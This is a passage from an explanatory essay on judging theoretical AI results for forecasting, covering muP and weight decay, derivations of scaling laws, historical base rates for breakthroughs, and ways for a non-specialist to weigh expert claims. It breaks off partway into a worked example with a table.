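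Outsiders had almost no warning. For decades researchers had lowered the number that they raised to the power *n*, without changing the form of the expression, so there was no trend leading toward the result. One specialist, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, had recorded real doubt. In 2019 he published his own probabilities for many unproved claims, and gave this hypothesis about a 70% chance of being true. He gave only about 25% to a stronger version, which the same result disproved. His estimates were a better guide than the confidence of colleagues who treated the hypothesis as settled, but they didn't indicate when it would be disproved.

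Minsky and Papert had proved the limits in *Perceptrons*, but readers applied them to machines that the theorems did not cover. The stronger hypothesis, by contrast, was an unproved assumption that had survived many attempts to break it. People had built theorems on it, including some about AI. In 2022 Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved that if the stronger hypothesis is true, the attention step in language models, which compares each word with the others, needs work proportional to the square of the text's length. Their reasoning is still valid, but it no longer establishes a limit, because its premise is false. This does not show that a faster exact method exists. When someone claims that AI "cannot" do something, it is worth checking whether the proof depends on an unproved assumption, since new algorithms can remove such a limit without any change in AI hardware or training data.

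### Whether the surprise carries over

AI improved quickly at mathematics largely because a computer can check the answers. During training, these checks provide a reliable reward for as many problems as developers can collect. Checking also helps when a finished model attempts an open problem. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A company that makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and a proof checker will find it. Without a checker, the correct attempt would be almost useless, because nobody could tell which one it was.

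Some of LEAP's more optimistic experts had given this reason in 2025, so it is not just hindsight. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, and AI companies chose it as a target and spent heavily on it. Human mathematicians had already produced much to build on, such as the forcing method and the number theory of the past fifty years.

Programming and theoretical computer science, unlike medicine, share most of these advantages, so forecasts for those two fields should change a lot. Medicine has only a few of the advantages. LEAP's median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 5% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2030, and panelists noted that drug approval typically takes more than ten years. A model that proposes better molecules does not make patients respond sooner in a trial. The mathematical results are therefore a reason to expect better drug candidates, but a much weaker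 reason to expect the drugs to reach the market sooner.

Yudkowsky reads the Riemann proof much more broadly. Williams quotes him calling it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", a warning sign that people had named in advance. Williams also considers the opposite, that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The results do count against the general argument that language models can never do original work because they only recombine known techniques. How strongly they count depends on what mathematicians find once they have studied the 17 million lines. The proof may contain new ideas, or it may combine known ones on a scale that no person could manage. Combining ideas on that scale would still be a remarkable ability, but it would help most in fields with many established results and an easy way to check each step.

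AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and medicine. Researchers can score a new training method automatically, but a convincing test may take weeks and a lot of compute, and a method that works on small models may fail on large ones. Williams suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimization that makes AI models more capable, and that faster progress could follow within months. If the resemblance is only partial, the time and compute needed for each test will slow that progress, although they did not slow the search for a proof.

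## The theory of deep learning since 2021: its promises and its record

In June 2021 Facebook AI (2021) announced a book by Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, who hoped to explain how neural networks learn. Both had trained as physicists, and they wrote the book after research with the mathematician Boris Hanin.

Facebook AI made two main promises. The first was that network designers would be able to "pick optimal hyperparameters without any training". Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training begins, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Engineers normally find a good learning rate by trying several. The second, more tentative promise was that a general theory "could potentially enable vastly more powerful AI models".

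In the same announcement Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, said that in the history of technology "the engineering artifact often comes first" and the theory later, citing the steam engine among his examples. That order gives forecasters less reason to hope that theory will signal breakthroughs in advance. Facebook AI drew a more hopeful lesson from the steam engine, saying that engineers made rapid improvements once they had a theory, and that the physics that grew out of this theory eventually led to the transistor.

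Both lessons are sound, but thermodynamics preceded the transistor by about a century, and a lead time that long is almost useless for predicting when a breakthrough will come.

### Correcting an infinitely wide network

Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, admitted that practitioners had "far outpaced the theorists". Their method starts with an imaginary network with infinitely many units in each layer. Before training, the connections are random, and the sum of the many signals reaching each unit follows a bell curve, much as the total of many dice does. This makes the network simple enough that a theorist can write down exactly what it will compute after training.

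Unfortunately, the infinite network they start from does not learn features, the internal patterns that a network picks out of its data, such as edges in a photograph. Its internal signals stay as random as they were at the start. Roberts and Yaida therefore add corrections for finite width:

*p*(*f*) = *p₀*(*f*) + *p₁*(*f*)/*n* + *p₂*(*f*)/*n*² + …

Here *n* is the width (the number of units per layer), *p*(*f*) is the probability that training produces the function *f*, and *p₀* is that probability at infinite width. The theory keeps the first correction and drops the rest. That correction is enough to restore the interactions between units, and with them feature learning. Facebook AI compared the infinite-width network to a model of billiard balls that pass straight through each other.

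The accuracy of the approximation depends on the network's depth-to-width ratio, *L*/*n*, where *L* is the number of layers and *n* is the width. At a ratio of zero, the network is effectively shallow. At a small positive ratio, it learns features and the first correction describes it well. At a large ratio, its behavior is chaotic and varies greatly between random starts. One version of GPT-3 has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a ratio of about 0.008. If the theory carried over to such a model, the first correction would be on the order of 1% and the second far smaller.

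The book mostly covers a simpler type of network than those behind language models. It also has no plots comparing the formulas with experiments. Roberts and Yaida wrote that they had checked everything privately and that readers could easily do the same.

Most engineers kept the width of their networks at about 100 times the depth, following experiments by Kaplan's group at OpenAI, rather than calculating the shape from this theory. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Hanin, showed that those experiments had been biased against deep networks, because the usual settings work badly as layers are added. With settings that theory had suggested, even a width of 10 times the depth came close to the best result. The theory helped to correct the rule of thumb, but Dey and colleagues still had to train many models to find out which shapes were good.

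### Two kinds of infinite width

Theorists can make a network infinitely wide in more than one way, and the choice decides whether it learns features.

Suppose a network adds up the signals from *n* units and multiplies the total by 1/√*n*. This is a natural choice because random signals partly cancel, so their total is only about √*n*. But training can push all the signals in the same direction. If each moves by *d*, the output changes by *n* × *d*/√*n*, or √*n* × *d*. With 10,000 units, each signal has to move by only 0.01 to change the output by 1, and with a million units, by only 0.001. At infinite width, the output changes but no single signal does, so the features stay fixed.

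In 2018, Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that the network's predictions in this case depend on a fixed measure of how similar two examples are, which they called the neural tangent kernel. However, real networks of modest width have outperformed their fixed-feature counterparts.

If the network multiplies the total by 1/*n* instead, moving every unit by *d* changes the output by *d*. Changing the output by 1 then requires every unit to move by 1, however many there are, so the features keep changing at any width. Several groups described this limit in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. By 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu had a version for deeper networks, and from it they derived a set of rules called the maximal update parametrization, or muP.

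Roberts and Yaida had developed corrections to the first limit, but work on the second limit came closest to fulfilling Facebook AI's promise about hyperparameters.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one. We can see why in a toy network whose output for an input of 1 is *v₁u₁* + … + *vₙuₙ*. In the standard setup, the *u*'s start at about 1 and the *v*'s at about 1/√*n*. A training step adds *θ* times each *u* to the matching *v*, and *θ* times each *v* to the matching *u*, where *θ* depends on the error.

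- The change in the *v*'s alters the output by *θ* times the sum of the *u*²'s, which is about *θn*.
- The change in the *u*'s alters it by *θ* times the sum of the *v*²'s, which is about *θ*.

At a width of 8,192, updating the *v*'s changes the output thousands of times as much as updating the *u*'s. An engineer can lower the learning rate until the updates to the *v*'s are harmless, but then the *u*'s hardly learn. Under muP, the *v*'s start at about 1/*n* and their learning rate is divided by *n*, while the learning rate of the *u*'s is multiplied by *n*. Updating either set then changes the output by about *θ* at every width.

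With Adam, a training algorithm used for most language models, the main rule is to divide the learning rate of the inner layers by the same factor that the width is multiplied by. A rate of 0.01 at a width of 256 becomes 0.000625 at 4,096. Engineers can therefore search for good settings on a small, cheap model and convert them for a larger one.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, tried this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They searched for settings on a model with about 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller, and then trained the large model once. The search cost 7% as much compute as the training run. These are some of the results:

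| Test | 6.7 billion, muP settings | 6.7 billion, original settings (retrained) | 6.7 billion, published | 13 billion, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text (lower is better) | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), no examples given | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, a few examples given | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag (likeliest ending), no examples given | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |

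Yang and colleagues judged their model comparable overall to the published one twice its size. They reported two flaws in the comparison. They trained their model with more precise arithmetic because it kept failing at lower precision, and the retrained model used a different form of attention by mistake. A test on BERT, an older language model, was cleaner. Settings copied with muP from a 13-million-parameter model cut the loss of the 350-million-parameter version from 1.731 to 1.683, while settings copied without muP made training fail.

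Yang and colleagues could not fully explain why the method is useful. The small model has to be wide enough that its best settings match the large model's, yet it must still perform much worse, or nobody would need the large one. They called this a theoretical puzzle. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Hayou gave the first formal proof that settings carry over across widths. That proof dates from 2026 and covers only linear networks.

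### A rule that works for another reason

Engineers began using muP before the proof. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists many openly documented language models that used some form of it. The evidence on commercial models is indirect. Meta used an in-house technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files suggest that xAI used muP for Grok-2, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the work by Yang and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI. The builders of a video model with 22 billion parameters also adopted muP, after checking that the best learning rate held from 30 million to 1 billion parameters (*Summer-22B*, 2026).

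The same study by Kosson and colleagues undermines the explanation for muP's success. The theory assumes that the effect of a given relative change in a layer's weights grows with the square root of the network's width. Kosson and colleagues measured this effect while training language models and found that the assumption holds only briefly. After that, the effect is about the same at every width, so muP's smaller steps for wide networks are too small.

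The method works because of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In the long run, the relative size of a step depends on the learning rate multiplied by the rate of decay. If a network becomes 16 times as wide, muP divides the learning rate by 16, and its theory prescribes relative steps a quarter as large. But the version of weight decay that works best in practice multiplies the rate of decay by 16, so the relative steps stay the same size rather than shrinking as the theory prescribes. Kosson and colleagues conclude that muP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and that engineers can get most of the benefit by raising the learning rate more slowly at the beginning.

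Other results are mixed too. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) tested muP on models that predict what a service's users will do next. The best learning rates stayed within a factor of 2 of each other with muP, compared with a factor of 5 without it, but muP gave a worse loss at every size. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) confirmed that the best rate carried over across widths, but found that longer training runs still needed a lower one.

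A result about network depth also surprised theorists. Yang and colleagues had argued from a rough calculation that settings could not truly carry over from shallow networks to deep ones. Dey and colleagues carried them over from 2 layers to 128 by dividing what each layer adds by the total number of layers and adjusting several other settings to match.

The promise of 2021 has partly come true. Engineers still rely on trial and error, but they can now do much of it on small models. Simon and colleagues' 2026 list of open questions includes whether theory can eliminate hyperparameters altogether.

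### Deriving the exponent of a scaling law

Scaling laws are a harder test because theorists have to predict a number, the exponent, which sets how steeply the error falls. Their early predictions were far too high. They have since proposed many explanations of why the curves are power laws, most for simplified models or artificial data.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, got much closer. They assume that the main benefit of more training text is that a model can make use of words further back. Their argument has three steps:

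1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, in proportion to *n*^(−*β*).
2. In a training text of *P* tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√*P*. The greatest distance a model can use is therefore proportional to *P*^(1/(2*β*)).
3. A model that makes good use of everything up to distance *n* has a loss above the floor in proportion to *n*^(−*γ*).

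Together, these imply that the loss above the floor is proportional to *P*^(−*γ*/(2*β*)). For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, *β* is 0.88 and *γ* is 0.325, so the exponent should be about 0.185. Ten times as much training text would let a model use context 3.7 times as long and would cut the loss above the floor by 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small models on both datasets and measured exponents that matched the predictions within the margins of error.

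They matched the curves without adjusting anything to fit them, which no earlier theory had done for language models. But this wasn't a forecast, because they estimated *γ* using the model they had trained on the most text, and anyone who has trained that series of models already has the scaling curve. A forecast would take statistics from a modest sample and predict a curve that nobody had measured. They also tested the theory only over distances of a few tens of tokens, while leading models handle more than 100,000 at a time.

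Simon and colleagues knew of this result and still wrote that no framework could reliably predict the exponents in advance in realistic settings. The fully rigorous theory is further behind and, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), does not yet cover transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (October 2026), Enoch and Dohmatob derived a scaling law from word frequencies in a toy model that looks only one word back. They noted that explanations remain limited "even in simple settings".

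Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that an undiscovered type of network may learn language with a larger scaling exponent, because on some artificial data, networks designed for images learn from fewer examples than transformers do. Such a network would be a major advance, since new designs have mostly lowered the scaling curve without making it steeper. The theory gives researchers a reason to look for such a network, but it doesn't predict when they might find one.

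### Learning mechanics and a reviewer who changed his mind

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues, a group of 14 mostly young researchers, drew this work together under the name "learning mechanics". They gave five lines of evidence that a scientific theory is on its way:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks without any nonlinear steps, for example, learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and realistic networks often learn simple patterns before complex ones.
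- Infinite limits, such as the two kinds of infinite width, explain behavior that also appears in finite networks.
- Simple empirical laws describe overall quantities such as the loss.
- Theorists can separate the effects of different hyperparameters, as muP does for width and learning rate.
- Networks of different designs often end up alike. Given the same starting noise, quite different diffusion models produce nearly identical pictures.

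Apart from scaling, the best example of an empirical law concerns the curvature of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, a training step with learning rate *η* multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − *ηc*, where *c* is the valley's curvature. If *η* is 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so each step overshoots but ends up closer to the bottom, while a curvature of 21 gives −1.1, so each step ends up further away. Steps stop getting closer when the curvature reaches 2/*η*, which is 20 here. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks on all their examples at once and found that the curvature tends to climb to about this limit and stay there. Theorists have since explained why it stays there, but not why it climbs that far in realistic networks.

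Practice came before theory here, as it did with scaling laws. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supports the research, Simon said this often happens at the large laboratories too. He said their scaling teams measure how one setting should change with another, and once they have a clear pattern, they can ask a theorist to explain it.

Simon and colleagues expect a theory to settle ten open questions within the next decade. They responded to the objection that AI will understand itself before people do by saying that AI working alone was unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning. That response looks weaker after the mathematical results of autumn 2026, although such a theory also needs experiments and good approximations, which a proof checker can't evaluate.

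*Quick Paper Review*, an online response, argued that the field had mostly explained things people already knew. Engineers had told its author that academic theory of this kind was no use to them for language models. He allowed muP as an exception, but pointed out that its rules could also be found by measurement or from a toy model.

A few days later he partly took this back, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of muP as one brilliant person's achievement, but after more reading he saw that Yang had built on earlier work at Google on how signals travel through random networks. He now credited the field with a tradition of cumulative progress and with predictions that had held up in practice. He still doubted that anyone was close to explaining why large networks generalize or which features they learn.

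His second view fits the record better, although work by Kosson and colleagues complicates it. They confirmed the prediction engineers cared about, that learning rates carry over, but found that the reasoning behind it did not hold for most of the training run.

### Weeks and months of progress

Theory led practice on the specific question of how to scale training settings with network width. Yang and Hu derived the rules in 2021, and Simon told Imbue that developers used them a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

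If algorithmic progress makes training three times as efficient every year, such results can be roughly converted into months of ordinary progress. Dey and colleagues saved 11.8% of the compute for a well-shaped model with 1.9 billion parameters, which equals about six weeks. They saved 34.4% on a model with 179 layers, which equals less than five months, but few engineers would build a model of that size so deep. If better settings alone had made the muP version of GPT-3 as good as a model twice its size, the gain would equal seven or eight months.

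Theory has therefore sped up practice modestly, through steady improvements. Measured rates of algorithmic progress already include whatever muP contributed, so a forecaster who extrapolates those rates and then adds more for muP would count it twice.

The theory did not signal the larger advances. OpenAI built ChatGPT, which came out 17 months after the 2021 announcement, with large models and training on human feedback, not with the equations in the book. Someone who had read the announcement as a sign that vastly more powerful models were near would have seemed farsighted, but only by coincidence.

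## How a non-specialist can weigh a theoretical result

Most people who read an announcement like Facebook AI's cannot check the equations behind it, but they can ask how often similar announcements have led to a breakthrough and how long it took. The answers give them a base rate, which they can adjust for whatever is unusual about the new result.

### Old algorithms and new datasets

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross looked up the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind six famous advances in AI.

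| Advance | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| Google's GoogLeNet recognizes objects, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
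| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |
| Average | about 18 years | under 3 years |

Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms for many breakthroughs already exist and lack only the right data. He thought that with suitable datasets, existing methods might let machines pass standardized exams and write long creative works within a few years. Language models now do both. But data alone was not enough, because these models are built on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, after he wrote.

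His list contains only successes. It leaves out every algorithm and every large dataset that no breakthrough followed, so readers can't use it to estimate a false-alarm rate for either.

The gap for datasets may also be short because researchers tend to collect data for a problem once their methods start to look promising, so a new dataset could reflect earlier progress. The choice of the "key" ingredient is debatable too. Deep Blue owed a lot to its custom chips, which are not in the comparison.

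### Which improvements mattered

Another way to get a base rate is to check which inventions made a measurable difference. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for language model training in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They replaced the components of a small modern model with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute.

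Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, 1/29 to reach a harder one, and an estimated 1/77 or so at the amount of compute typical of 2017. By extending the curves to 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012.

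| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

(The gains multiply, so the shares are shares of the logarithm.)

The transformer's designers arrived at it by building and testing networks, and Hoffmann and colleagues found their rule by measurement, so neither of the two big changes came from a theorem. Most improvements of any kind also matter little. An outsider should therefore start by assuming that any particular theoretical result is unlikely to matter much.

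These figures are rough. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the conclusions depend on extending the curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Better training settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, which may matter just as much. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, noted that the Chinese model Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributed almost entirely to its training data. He suggested testing this by training old and new designs on both old and new data. In September 2026, Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported such an experiment. Between 2019 and 2025, better public data made training 12 times as efficient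 and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, judged by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

That seems to support Wissner-Gross, but the experiment was also small. According to its write-up, new designs may have mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small models can't reveal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which a better algorithm improves AI only if developers have enough compute to use it. A reader who hears of a promising new method should therefore ask how much compute it needs and whether anyone has that much.

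### Two verdicts on basic research

In the 1960s, two US government agencies studied whether basic research leads to useful inventions and came to opposite conclusions.

*Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) traced 20 weapons and other military systems back to 710 research "events", each a new idea and the work that tested it. Of these events, 61% were aimed at the needs of a specific system. More than 85% of the technological ones happened after engineers working on an application had defined the problem. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a system, while some research done purely to extend knowledge took 20 years or more.

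The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, sponsored the reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. TRACES covered five innovations, including the video tape recorder, the electron microscope and oral contraceptives. About 70% of the events behind them were research with no practical mission. Scientists had done 70% of that research at least 20 years before the innovation and 85% at least ten years before.

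Much of the disagreement is due to how far back each study looked. Project Hindsight counted only work done since the Second World War, so it excluded most of the period in which TRACES found its basic research. It also gave all events equal weight, so the transistor counted as much as a minor improvement. According to its preface, it did not examine the role of basic science. TRACES has also been criticized, with Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accusing the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the military's results in advance.

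The two studies are easier to reconcile for a forecaster. Both are consistent with basic research being necessary, but a result that precedes an invention by 20 or 30 years doesn't help anyone predict when the invention will arrive. Research aimed at a known problem gives a more useful warning, and the nine-year lead time in Project Hindsight is close to those in Go, poker and image generation. However, both studies started from finished inventions, so neither shows how much research of either kind produced nothing.

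### Predicting how but not when

A reader might ask an AI model to judge a new result. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, and asked six models about advances that came after their training data ended.

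The models were good at choosing which approach would work. When asked which of four approaches to a problem would succeed, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models were much worse at predicting whether an advance would happen. None was right more than 53% of the time, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. They also expected advances too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and almost three years for the older GPT-4o. In one case, GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid drugs that researchers published in December 2025.

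This resembles the position of Szilard, who knew what kind of element would sustain a chain reaction but not whether or when anyone would find one. But the test makes the contrast look sharper than it is. The question about mechanisms includes the right answer among the choices and assumes that the advance will happen. The question about dates covers only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a sensible forecaster who allowed for later dates would give dates that were too late on average. When asked whether an advance would happen, GPT-5.4 also did hardly any better on findings published before its training data ended, so part of the difficulty may be telling a real finding from a slightly altered one.

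Predicting which of two methods will work better seems to be easier than predicting when either will succeed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave models descriptions of two research ideas and asked which would score higher on a benchmark. A small model trained for the task was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. A non-specialist can reasonably ask a model which of two approaches looks stronger, but should put less trust in its answer about when either will succeed.

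### The argument from a new paradigm

People often start from the theoretical claim that language models can never reach human-level AI. They conclude that it requires a new paradigm (a fundamentally different approach) and must therefore be decades away.

Yann LeCun, a well-known skeptic, argues that a system trained mainly to predict text does not acquire a good model of the physical world and can't plan properly. He also argues that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each word has a 1% chance of making the answer permanently wrong, a 100-word answer avoids this 37% of the time and a 500-word answer less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake, but reasoning models often do.

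The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks handle cases similar to their training data but fail unpredictably on others. He wants to combine them with programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. The mathematical proofs of 2026 partly fit his proposal, since a language model wrote them and a rule-based program checked them. But they also show how much language models can do with that kind of help.

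Scott Alexander's reply, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, grants that a new paradigm may be necessary and attacks the last step. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose that today is a random moment in the gap between two paradigms. There is then a 25% chance that today falls in the last quarter of the gap, and in that case the time remaining is at most a third of the time already elapsed. More generally, if *t* years have passed since the last paradigm, the chance that the next one arrives within *s* years is

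*s* / (*t* + *s*)

LeCun thinks the replacement for language models may still use deep learning, so Alexander counts from the transformer in 2017. Nine years have passed since then, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For Marcus, Alexander counts from the start of modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. Those 16 years give a 25% chance within about five years and a 50% chance within 16.

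Alexander notes that three to five years is about how long people who believe in language models expect human-level AI to take. But this compares a 25% chance with a typical expectation. By his own formula, the dates with even odds are 2035 and 2042.

The result also depends heavily on the starting point. Counting from the first reasoning models in 2024 gives a 25% chance of the next paradigm arriving within eight months, while counting from the first neural networks of the 1950s gives the same chance within about 23 years. The formula estimates only when the next paradigm will arrive, and that paradigm might not be enough for human-level AI. If it has a 50% chance of being enough, the 25% falls to 12.5%.

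The formula itself has some evidence behind it, because it matches the gaps between records that Yin and Wang found. However, they measured time in attempts, and most of their records were small refinements. AI research has grown quickly, so the same number of attempts now takes less time. If the number of attempts per year had grown by 25% a year since 2017, making a third as many attempts again would take little more than a year. On the other hand, the easiest discoveries may be gone. Alexander thinks these two effects usually cancel out, but that AI's unusually fast growth will make progress quicker than Lindy's law suggests.

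He also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly once someone finds it. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computers now exist. If language models stopped improving, he thinks, laboratories would try the alternatives they already know and within months find one that works. This is optimistic, because it assumes a good alternative is already available and that researchers would recognize it.

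Alexander's argument defeats the claim that if human-level AI needs a new paradigm, it must be far away. The argument leaves a very wide range of dates possible, but it doesn't show that an early date is likely.

### Experts without a theory

Some people would go further and discount the experts altogether. The online essay *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* argues that AI researchers have nothing like the precise mathematics physicists use to describe the behavior of electrons, and that they choose many of their designs by trial and error. It concludes that their forecasts, like an ordinary person's, rest more on watching rapid progress than on deep insight, and that readers should doubt predictions of human-level AI within 50 years.

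The premise is mostly right, but the conclusion does not follow. Commenters on the essay replied that if nobody understands why deep learning works, nobody can be confident that it will stop working, and that "more than 50 years" isn't the default answer.

Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of human-level AI before 2030, an 80% chance between 2030 and 2060, and a 10% chance after that. A reader who doubts the expert might average this forecast with a vaguer one of 25%, 50% and 25%. The result is 17.5%, 65% and 17.5%. Trusting the expert less has made both early and late dates more likely.

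Having a theory does not always make experts more trustworthy, although another commenter argued that it should if lacking one makes them less so. The AI researchers of 50 years earlier, such as Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had a theory of problem solving but would have been poor guides to human-level AI.

The lack of a theory is also weak evidence that progress will slow. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that AI developers can train systems directly on the measures they use to judge them, which lets performance improve without much understanding. In medicine, ethical and practical limits prevent such rapid trial and error. There are better reasons to be wary of the experts' predicted dates, such as how much their answers change when a survey rewords the question.

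### Four tests of a theoretical result

An outsider can learn a lot about a new result by asking what people have been able to do with it, even without following its proof.

**Does it yield a method that someone can run?** A theorem about what is possible in principle may have no practical effect for decades. Once a theory leads to an algorithm, other people can test whether it works. Because an algorithm that works in principle can take longer than the age of the universe to finish, it helps to check whether researchers outside the original group have run it on an ordinary problem.

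**Did it predict a number before anyone measured it?** Theorists can usually adjust an explanation to fit a curve they have already seen, so a correct prediction made in advance is stronger evidence. How strong depends on how often a wrong theory would also get close enough. If it would do so one time in five, the likelihood ratio is at most 5, and if half the time, at most 2. As muP showed, a correct prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was right, though an engineer may only need the number to be correct.

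Predictions that a trend is about to end deserve the same treatment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes a University of Pennsylvania paper arguing that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete was about to level off. On the day the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend. Two new models don't rule out a later plateau, but until a curve starts to flatten, it looks much like one that never will. Someone who predicts a plateau should therefore say when it will come and how high it will be.

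**Does a small demonstration get better with scale?** A single result on a small model is weak evidence, whether impressive or disappointing. If a method saves 60% of the compute on a small model, 40% on one ten times larger and 15% on one a hundred times larger, it will probably be useless at full size. A method that saves 15%, 40% and 60% is much more promising, despite its weaker first result. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some valuable methods may even do harm at small scale, so this test will miss some breakthroughs. Most outsiders can't run such experiments, but they can check whether a paper reports results for at least three model sizes.

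**Have rival groups adopted it?** A company that switches to a competitor's method risks its own money and has no reason to flatter the inventor. This is probably the strongest of the four tests, but it gives the least warning, because a method that several large laboratories already use may be about to produce a breakthrough or may have already produced one. Laboratories also keep some methods secret, so a lack of visible adoption is only weak evidence against a result.

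### Choosing between experts

When specialists disagree about a result, a reader also has to decide whom to believe. In the philosophy paper *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers how a novice can choose between two experts without becoming one. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records.

Novices usually can't judge the technical arguments themselves, but they can see whether experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps ignoring them, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman cautions that quick, polished answers may show only that someone is a practiced debater.

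Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it appears, because experts influence one another. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of important results and 40% of unimportant ones. An endorsement then doubles the odds that a result is important. If a second expert is equally good and judges independently, endorsements from both quadruple the odds. But if the second expert just repeats the first one's opinion, the odds still only double, and a thousand such followers would not change that. Followers who agree only some of the time also add no evidence, as long as they are just as likely to agree when the first expert is wrong as when the first expert is right.

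Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have noticed a mistake the first one missed. When a dozen researchers praise a new theory on the day it comes out, most of them have probably read only the announcement. It is much better evidence if one specialist has spent a month looking for errors and found none.

Interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies paid for by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those paid for by drug companies. A whole field can also share a bias, for example when everyone in it depends on the same source of money. Project Hindsight and TRACES reached opposite conclusions, and each suited the agency that paid for the study.

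Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In his example, only a specialist in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see who was right. Few long-range forecasts about AI have reached the point where anyone can check them, so track records are scarcest where a reader needs them most. Some later philosophers have objected that using these criteria well also takes expertise. The objection is fair, but it applies less to simple questions such as who paid for the work.

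### An invented announcement

Suppose a university group announces a mathematical theory of learning and a training method, derived from it, that needs much less data. Journalists report that human-level AI is now close. A reader wants to know how likely the method is to lead to a fundamental breakthrough within five years. All the figures in this example are invented.

The reader first needs a base rate, which should come from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the theory papers that won prizes at a conference ten years ago. If two of 50 such papers led to a breakthrough within five years, the starting probability is 4%, or odds of 1 to 24.

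The reader then applies the four tests and estimates how common each test's outcome would be among results that lead to a breakthrough and among those that don't.

| Finding | Results that lead to a breakthrough | Other results | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
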